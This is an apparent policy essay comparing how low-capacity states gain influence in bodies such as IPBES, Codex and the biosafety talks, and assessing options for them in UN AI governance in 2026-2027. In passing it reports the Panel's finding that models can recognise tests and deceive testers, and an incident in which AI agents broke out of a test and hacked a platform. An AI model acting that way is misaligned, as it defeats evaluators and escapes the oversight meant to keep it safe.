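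IPBES also changed what its authors may use as evidence when its members adopted a formal approach to Indigenous and local knowledge in 2017. Authors hold workshops with Indigenous representatives during an assessment, ask communities for material and invite them to comment on drafts. IPBES experts had already met beekeepers, farmers and other knowledge holders in Panama for the 2016 pollinator assessment. The 2019 global assessment, by 145 authors from 50 countries, used this kind of knowledge along with about 15,000 scientific and government sources. It reported that 72% of the indicators developed by Indigenous peoples and local communities showed nature deteriorating in ways that mattered to them, and governments approved that figure in the summary.

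This comes closer to passing the test on evidence than almost anything else the IPCC has done. But much local knowledge still reached the authors through publications, so communities that no researcher had visited contributed less. The gain also went to communities rather than states. A Sámi herder in Norway can benefit from the rule as much as a farmer in Benin, and either may disagree with the government that represents them.

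Governments and organisations nominate early-career researchers for the fellowship programme, and those whom IPBES selects join a chapter team with an experienced author as mentor. They do substantial work on the text, more than most trainees elsewhere are offered. But the programme is also open to rich countries. In *Building capacity for the science-policy interface on biodiversity and ecosystem services* (2020), Karin Gustafsson, Isabel Díaz-Reviriego and Esther Turnhout link it to "neoliberal governance", a term for arrangements that leave individuals to compete and improve themselves. Their warning is fair, because a fellowship mainly benefits the fellow's career, and the fellow may later take a job abroad.

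### The mechanisms side by side

The table covers these three bodies and the cases from climate, the internet, biosafety and weapons talks. The last column shows which of the four tests (question, wording, evidence, and the right to block or check) the best case passed.

| Mechanism | Best case | Weakest case | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid travel | Codex: attendance by developing members up from 17% to about 26% | IPCC: some travel money unspent for lack of available experts | None by itself |
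| Reserved or added seats | Working Group on Internet Governance: a broader definition and a new forum | Basel Committee: ten emerging economies, low engagement | Question, wording |
| Fellowships and training | Codex: Bhutan's cardamom standard | ICANN: fellows attend, with no proof of later effect | Question, probably wording |
| Co-chairs from developing countries | Biosafety: Cameroon's ambassador chaired the drafting on precaution | IPCC: decades of shared chairs, no finding traceable to them | Wording, probably |
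| Pooled expertise | Small islands: 1.5 °C in the Paris Agreement | Biosafety: a roster of experts that few countries used | Question, wording, some evidence |
| Bloc with a common text | Biosafety: the African draft | Autonomous weapons: large groups reusing old statements | Question, wording |
| Right to approve or refuse | ICANN: 60% of a region's governments had to back .africa | Autonomous weapons: consensus let big arms producers hold out | Blocking |
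| Duty on others to supply evidence | Biosafety: exporters' files on seed | Biosafety: grain that "may contain" modified organisms | Checking |
| Research at home | India's methane measurements | Mexico: many maize scientists, but a lost trade case | Wording |
| Rules admitting other evidence | IPBES: Indigenous and local knowledge | IPCC: an unreviewed report behind the glacier error | Evidence |

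In the table, pooled expertise gets some credit on evidence because the islands' regional centres testified alongside the IPCC. The seats row makes seats look more effective than they were, because the internet group's members could write their own report, while Basel's newcomers joined a committee with established habits. A right to refuse appears as both a success and a failure because consensus protects every participant, including those who want no rule at all. It helped developing countries most when they wanted to stop or delay something, as Egziabher did in the biosafety talks.

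The regional website for African Codex members is another case of pooled expertise that failed. It had a database of the continent's experts, but countries didn't send in updates, and Slorach and colleagues found the site underused.

### What the comparison can support

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), by the political scientist Barbara Geddes, describes the main danger. Scholars had argued that repressing trade unions helped poor countries to grow, citing fast growers such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil. When Geddes looked at a much wider set of developing countries, the relationship largely disappeared. Many countries had repressed unions and stayed poor, but nobody had written about them in this context.

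The same could be true of alliances and shared lawyers. Historians wrote about AOSIS because it got 1.5 °C into a treaty. Some other group of small states may have hired equally good advisers on fisheries or shipping and got nothing, and that group would be hard to find. Nobody knows how many blocs have pooled their experts, but suppose that 30 have and that three of them won something important. If only those three have a written history, pooling appears to work every time, when it worked for one bloc in ten.

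Several mechanisms also operated at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated. The islands had a formal review and rich allies as well as pooled experts, and the biosafety negotiators had a helpful chair and European support as well as a common draft. Richer allies are the most serious rival explanation, because they were present for two of the biggest successes and missing from several failures. The weapons talks are a partial exception, since small states changed the vocabulary there despite resistance from the largest military powers.

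Some comparisons hold more of the surroundings constant:

- In the 1995 dispute over the value of a life, the same governments faced the same numbers in two IPCC documents. The summary, which they had a right to approve, changed, and the chapter did not.
- African governments had a rule behind them over .africa and won, while Amazon basin governments could only advise on .amazon and lost. The cases differ in other ways, though, since Amazon could afford a long legal fight.
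- Under one biosafety treaty, exporters owe importing governments evidence about modified seed but not about modified grain.

These comparisons support the claim that formal rights matter even for states with few specialists. But states had to win those rights first, and powerful countries probably concede a right more easily when they lose little by it. Exporters accepted the strict procedure for seed and refused it for grain, which was most of their trade. A right of refusal over something that matters more to rich countries might be both more valuable and almost impossible to get. So a small state can't simply choose the most effective mechanism in the table.

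The best-supported claim is that paid travel alone gives little influence. Three separate organisations provide evidence for it, and the Codex evidence comes from a review that FAO itself commissioned. Travel money is still useful, because someone has to be in the room to use a right of refusal, and several small island states missed the IPCC's Bangkok session for lack of money.

There is also fairly good evidence that arriving early with a complete draft helps. It did so in the 1994 climate talks, the biosafety talks and the weapons talks, under different chairs and with different allies. In each case, the record shows that opponents had to respond to the draft. An unknown number of other drafts were ignored, so any estimate of how often this works is less reliable.

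Domestic research changed findings most directly, and did so without help from rich allies. For example, research by Indian laboratories lowered the estimate of methane from rice fields. But India is not a low-capacity state in climate science. For Bhutan or Benin, the nearest equivalent is a regional centre, and the evidence on such centres comes mainly from island states. The evidence on co-chairs is too thin to support any claim. A chair can choose the order of business and the first draft, which should matter, but no study has separated that effect from the other influences on a meeting.

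### Does training postpone a share in decisions?

Most of the organisations in this comparison have offered training, which its defenders see as a slow but necessary base. Codex delegates who could attend but had no data had little effect on the standards, and officials in the countries that Slorach and colleagues visited all agreed that they needed more training in scientific work. Brazil shows what a country with a strong base can do. It has a national working group for each Codex committee, attended 35 of 38 meetings between mid-2007 and mid-2009, and started work on its own standard for contaminants in Brazil nuts.

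Critics reply that organisations offer training when they don't want to share decisions. The offer implies that poor countries must first become competent, while the people who run the body decide what competence means and the body keeps adopting rules. The IPCC has known since 1990 that a shortage of trained people was an obstacle, and many countries still supply no authors. Some governments have taken the critics' side on spending. In 2008, according to FAO, many Latin American delegations wanted the Codex fund to pay for meetings and not for capacity building. They had a direct interest, since their region was losing travel money. The request made sense for several of them, which already had capable food agencies and mainly lacked air fares, but it would not have suited Guinea-Bissau.

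The critics' claim about motives is hard to prove. An organisation that offers fellowships may sincerely think that skills are the main problem, and often it will be right. The effect on timing is easier to examine, because biosafety reversed the usual order. Governments got the right to demand evidence in 2000, and donors paid for laws and training afterwards. Sixteen years later, only about half of the parties had a full system. This supports the defenders' point that capacity grows slowly, but it undermines the idea that rights have to wait for capacity, because a ministry that hired biologists late could still use the right. Codex countries that waited until they had data skills had no equivalent option, since the standards adopted in the meantime already applied to their exports.

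A government given rights first may use them badly, as Ethiopia arguably did with its first biosafety law. But Ethiopia was able to amend the law.

Training seems to last longest when officials have an immediate use for it. Bhutan's officials, for example, had a spice standard to write. Where no such task followed, the results often faded. Slorach and colleagues report that some national Codex committees met every objective of an FAO project, then deteriorated after it ended because money ran short or the government changed. Trained staff also moved to other jobs because their posts offered few incentives to stay. A country that keeps losing staff this way can run training projects for 20 years and end up with roughly the same number of specialists. A salary for the one person who knows the subject would probably do more than another workshop, but donors usually fund temporary projects.

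## Which of these mechanisms exist for AI?

By December 2026, AI governance had some version of most mechanisms that gave low-capacity states influence in other fields, but it lacked the two that would help most with checking claims. No international rule obliged developers to supply evidence to the countries that import their systems. No body employed a team of AI specialists to work for states that have none, as advisers did for small island states on climate.

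| Mechanism | What AI governance has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paid travel | Voluntary gifts from a few donors | A guaranteed budget |
| Co-chairs | Saint Kitts and Nevis, with South Korea, for 2027 | Evidence that a co-chair changes the text |
| Training | Over 20 centres in a planned UN network | Money, because the Global Fund is still a proposal |
| Bloc with a common text | G77 statements, an African Union strategy | A draft that others have to answer |
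| Right to refuse | Consent to the "common understandings" due in 2027 | Any say over the Panel's findings |
| Duty to supply evidence | Voluntary access for a few rich governments | A duty towards importing states |
| Pooled expertise | General research bodies and UN agencies | AI specialists who work for low-capacity states |

### The network of centres and the Global Fund

The Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building began with a joint call by Kenya and Saudi Arabia at the General Assembly. Governments nominate national institutions to take part. According to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, 14 countries had done so by February 2026, including Brazil, China and India. Four of the 14 (Ethiopia, Guinea, Rwanda and Senegal) are on the UN's list of least developed countries.

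Guterres told the Geneva meeting that the network would share knowledge, promote cooperation and widen access to training. He didn't say it would give advice during negotiations. A centre in Conakry with two good evaluators could still help Guinea's diplomats, but someone in the foreign ministry would have to think of calling it. The biosafety roster and the African Codex database both failed partly because governments neglected them. The AI network has a better chance because it consists of institutions with their own staff rather than names on a list.

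The Global Fund for AI is less advanced. The UN's advisory body proposed it in 2024, and governments then asked Guterres for ways to pay for AI capacity. His July 2025 report offered only voluntary options, with the aim of a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for every country (Digital Watch, *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*). At a summit in Delhi in February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026), and in July he promised that detailed recommendations would follow shortly. In late November the fund was still a proposal, according to allAfrica (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to raise the money.

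Guterres called the fund's $3 billion target less than 1% of a single technology company's yearly revenue, which is true only of the very largest companies. He also put private investment in AI infrastructure at nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. The target is about 0.6% of that, so the fund can't buy poorer countries a serious share of the world's computing power.

Split equally among the 134 countries of the G77, $3 billion comes to about $22 million each, enough to pay 20 specialists $100,000 a year for 11 years. The same sum would run out much faster if spent on computing power, and the chips would be out of date within a few years. Participants at a November summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, suggested a cheaper approach, in which neighbouring countries share regional pools of chips (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).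 Either way, voluntary contributions may not be enough. The Codex fund relied on them and fell far behind its target.

### African coordination

The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in 2024. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* argues that African delegations need one coordinated position based on that strategy, because their states will otherwise keep negotiating individually with the dominant regulatory blocs. The Union doesn't appear to have agreed on such a position for the Dialogue, but it has shown that it can. In early 2024 it adopted a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace, a subject at least as technical.

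The strategy could not serve as a negotiating text in its current form, because it mostly advises African governments on domestic policy. By contrast, the African biosafety draft of the 1990s contained articles that exporters had to accept, amend or reject.

Agreeing on new articles would be harder now. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) records that at the General Assembly in September 2026, South Africa demanded a stake in the rules, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo backed the Dialogue and a capacity-building fund. Nigeria's vice president was more worried about caution than about AI: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." A common African text could leave that disagreement aside and ask developers to report how well their systems work in African languages. Nigeria could support that demand because it is about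 getting a product that works.

South Africa and Congo also linked AI to the minerals they export. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and prices rose when it suspended exports in 2025, so it has some bargaining power. But governments usually sell minerals through bilateral deals, the kind of separate negotiation that Research ICT Africa warns about.

Other help will come too late for the 2027 talks. In June 2026, a consortium of African and European organisations began a four-year research and advocacy project to bring African perspectives into AI rules (Whitehead, 2026, *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project to Centre African Values*). Most of its findings will arrive after governments have reviewed the Compact.

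Regional groups of testers may be more practical. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* presents the AI Safety Network of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, as an example of pooled resources and market leverage. Singapore also belongs to the international network of testing institutes, so it could pass methods on to Laos or Cambodia. Kenya is in the international network too and could do the same in East Africa, though it probably has far fewer evaluators to spare.

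### Where a small state could change the 2027 text

The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October the President of the General Assembly appointed two Co-Chairs, Mutryce Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Their job is harder than that of their predecessors, who only had to summarise. According to the Center on International Cooperation, they must consult governments to "agree on common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.

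Aneja and Gupta read the earlier choice of El Salvador and Estonia as an effort to shift influence away from the usual Western group. Choosing Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people, goes further. The role doesn't let its government promote its own views, since chairs are supposed to be neutral, and South Korea has far more staff to do the drafting. Williams can do more about procedure. She could propose the biosafety talks' limit of two drafting groups at a time, and circulate drafts early enough for a ministry to read them.

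A state that waits until the Dialogue in May 2027 to take part will be late. In 2026 the Co-Chairs invited views 110 days before the Dialogue and proposed its themes a few weeks later. The same spacing would put the invitation in mid-January 2027 and the themes in about February. The consultations on common understandings come next, and they are the first stage at which a government can withhold consent. The first Co-Chairs recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", so most of the important wording is open.

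A small state would do best to propose one sentence that it can defend without a laboratory, such as "Developers should give governments that buy AI systems a summary of safety tests, with results for each language in which the system will operate." A group like the Caribbean Community could put this forward in January, so that other governments have to respond. Somebody will probably try to replace "should give" with "are encouraged to consider giving", and the delegate needs instructions from home on whether to accept that.

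The General Assembly's review in September is the last chance to change how the Dialogue and the Panel are set up. Participants in a July discussion that Brookings summarised pointed out that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, while Panel members serve until 2029. Governments that want a third Dialogue, or a formal way for states to put questions to the Panel, will have to get it written into the outcome of that review.

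Thematic sessions offer a smaller opportunity. According to a United Nations transcript, a member state and a non-governmental participant were to co-chair each one in Geneva. If New York keeps that format, a state with one knowledgeable diplomat could co-chair a session on a subject it cares about.

#### Regional meetings and visas

Regional consultations would let officials agree on wording before they fly to New York, as African delegates did at their biosafety workshop. The Center on International Cooperation proposed them for the first Dialogue, along with online participation. Five civil society coalitions have asked for continued regional and online meetings, two weeks' notice for speakers, and help with visas (CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*).

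Visas matter more in New York than they did in Geneva. The United States has a legal duty to admit people travelling on UN business, yet in 2025 it refused visas to Palestinian officials before the General Assembly. Campaigners and academics usually have more trouble getting visas than diplomats do, so the people most likely to be missing are those who know how an AI system fails in a particular town. Online access is only a partial substitute because it covers the speeches but not the corridor conversations where delegates often settle wording.

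### The United States, China and the pacing of AI

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to the Geneva Dialogue, where her remarks stressed adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings. But it objects to what the talks might become. In September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)).

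A government that attends but opposes any result can be more of an obstacle than one that stays away, because it can weaken any text the others want to adopt by consensus. The Assembly can also vote, as it did on the Panel's members, when 117 states outvoted the United States. But a text adopted over US opposition would carry less weight with the US government, whose country hosts most of the leading developers. On biosafety, the main exporter stayed outside the treaty, but its companies still had to meet the import laws of countries that had joined.

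China and the United States also offer small states other initiatives to join. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach. El Salvador joined an American-led group on chip and mineral supplies the same month, days before co-chairing the UN Dialogue. Joining several groups may bring investment, but each adds meetings for the same two officials.

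Some governments now want to slow the development of the most powerful models. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that he took such calls seriously, and added, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He feared that a few countries or companies would control access. The American block on Anthropic's models in June gives this worry some basis.

A good reply to Dar is that a slowdown would give poorer countries time to repair their defences, and they are among the least able to cope if AI finds flaws in their banks' software. It might even narrow the gap, because it would hold back the leaders. Whether pacing turns into gatekeeping depends on its terms. A hospital in Karachi would lose nothing under a limit on training stronger models, but it would lose out if only allied governments could use the strongest existing ones. Pakistan and like-minded states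 could therefore support a slowdown on condition that tested models stay available to everyone.

### A duty on developers to supply evidence

Even rich governments mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share, the Scientific Panel found (Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*). A few have negotiated more access. Under a voluntary American scheme, developers can give the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and five leading developers have testing agreements with an American government centre. States that import AI have no comparable arrangements.

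The argument for a duty to disclose test results is the one that worked for seeds. The seller has already run the tests and can hand over the results far more cheaply than the buyer could repeat them. Under such a duty, a company selling a diagnostic tool to Zambia's hospitals would supply a summary of its tests, the languages and patient groups they covered, and any known failures. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to prepare technical documents, so part of this information is already written down.

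Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, came closest to proposing such a duty at the Bridgetown summit. An interviewer asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and whether a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She said yes to both, and wanted the power to stop using a product to be "a condition of the sale". At the summit, President Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that 18 leaders and 11 AI executives have signed, before they get access to markets. Neither asked for test results as such, though a government without evidence about a model would have little idea when to cut it off.

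The objections are serious, though some have workable answers.

- **Cost.** A developer might skip a small market instead of filling in its forms, as the owners of Bt cotton did with Ethiopia. Countries can reduce that risk by agreeing on one form for a whole region, and by accepting documents written for the EU.
- **Trade secrets.** Companies will resist showing how their systems work. As with seeds, they could keep commercial details secret but not the summary. Some trade agreements forbid governments to demand source code, but test results aren't source code.
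- **Speed.** A ministry has 270 days to decide on a new seed. Developers may release several models in that time, and update them without notice. A file due at the moment of sale, with no waiting period and a fresh summary after major changes, would suit AI better.
- **Misuse.** A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards in Chichewa would help criminals. Summaries can give failure rates and leave out methods, at the price of being harder to check.

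AI also differs from seed in ways that make the evidence weaker. The Panel found that models can recognise when they are being tested and may then deceive the tester, so a good test result is less reassuring than a good field trial. Anyone with a phone can also use a foreign chatbot without going through an importer or customs, so a duty at the point of sale would reach hospitals, banks and ministries but miss most private use.

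Governments could start without a treaty because they are large customers themselves, but few use that position. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that 83% of OECD members have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment. If a rich government doesn't ask its suppliers for evidence, a low-capacity state will find it harder to insist on it alone. Guterres's call from Bridgetown brings the demand into the UN's work by asking states to agree within a year on a framework that includes basic transparency and independent evaluation. However, strict testing rules would also apply to a start-up in Dakar that can't pay for the tests, which is Pakistan's gatekeeping problem again. Exempting small developers, other than in uses such as medicine, would avoid most of that problem.

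### A shared technical staff

The Dialogue has a joint secretariat, drawn from the ITU, UNESCO, the UN's digital office and the Secretary-General's office. It organises meetings for all 193 states, so it can't tell Malawi privately that a proposed clause is bad for Malawi. A shared technical staff would do that, and would also read developers' documents and prepare amendments. The South Centre would be a natural host for this staff. It already works for developing countries, and it told the Geneva meeting that these countries should take part "substantively" in setting AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks (South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)).

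The pace of AI evidence strengthens the case. The UN's AI panel reports far more often than the IPCC, and publishes briefs between its yearly reports. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and by September the Panel had described the incident in a brief. Frequent publication helps a state whose problem the Panel overlooked, because the next chance to have it covered is only months away. But it also requires one official to keep reading all year. A careful study of a model in a district hospital may take so long that the model is off the market before the study ends, so somebody has to pass on early findings while they still matter.

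Cost is the weakest objection. Fifteen specialists at $200,000 each, including travel and offices, would cost $3 million a year, or about $22,000 for each member of the G77. Salaries could still be a problem, since AI companies pay experienced evaluators much more.

Political disagreement among developing countries is a bigger obstacle. Argentina's president argued in September against regulating AI in advance, while Türkiye's president wanted a UN convention, so a staff serving every developing country would often have no agreed position to work from. The small islands' advisers, by contrast, had clients who wanted the same thing. Several small teams, such as one for the Caribbean and one for East Africa, would therefore work better than a single large one, even if they cost more in total. Donors may also steer a team's priorities, and a developer would hesitate to give confidential files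 to people who answer to dozens of governments. But a team could do most of its work on public documents, which low-capacity states often lack the time to read.

### Can open models and AI assistants supply the expertise?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A university in Kampala can test one in Luganda without asking the developer's permission, and a foreign government can't switch off its copy. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* suggests widening access further through open licences with safeguards and patent pools, in which owners share rights to important techniques. The Panel's November *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* (UN Innovation Network) adds that countries can build test sets with native speakers, and that narrow tools for health and farming have already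 brought documented benefits without a frontier model.

A ministry can learn only some of what it needs to know from open weights. Testing an open model reveals little about the closed one that the country's largest bank has bought, and weights are normally released without the training data. Mottley's switch also wouldn't work on open models, because criminals can copy a model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw the copies.

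AI assistants could do more for the lone diplomat. They can compare two drafts in seconds, point out a change like the one that took military AI off the Dialogue's agenda, and explain its legal effect.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of AI assistance for small delegations. The available evidence is indirect and comes from much weaker models than today's. In a 2023 experiment, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks. Those who could use ChatGPT finished about 40% faster and wrote better texts, and the weaker writers gained most. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser over WhatsApp and found no change in average results, because stronger businesses improved and weaker ones did worse.

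The two findings are compatible. Drafting a statement resembles the writing tasks, where anyone can see whether the result reads well. Deciding which clause to fight for is more like running a business, where advice helps people who can tell good suggestions from bad ones. An assistant would therefore help a small delegation more with reading and drafting than with judgement, though better models may have since narrowed that difference.

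Large delegations have the same assistants but probably gain less than a lone diplomat, since a team of thirty already had people to read every draft. Any diplomat who pastes a negotiating position into a commercial service discloses it to a foreign company. Running an open-weight model on the ministry's own server avoids this. A model might also give slanted advice about rules for its own developer. A diplomat can partly check for this by giving the same draft to an American model and a Chinese one and looking at where they disagree.
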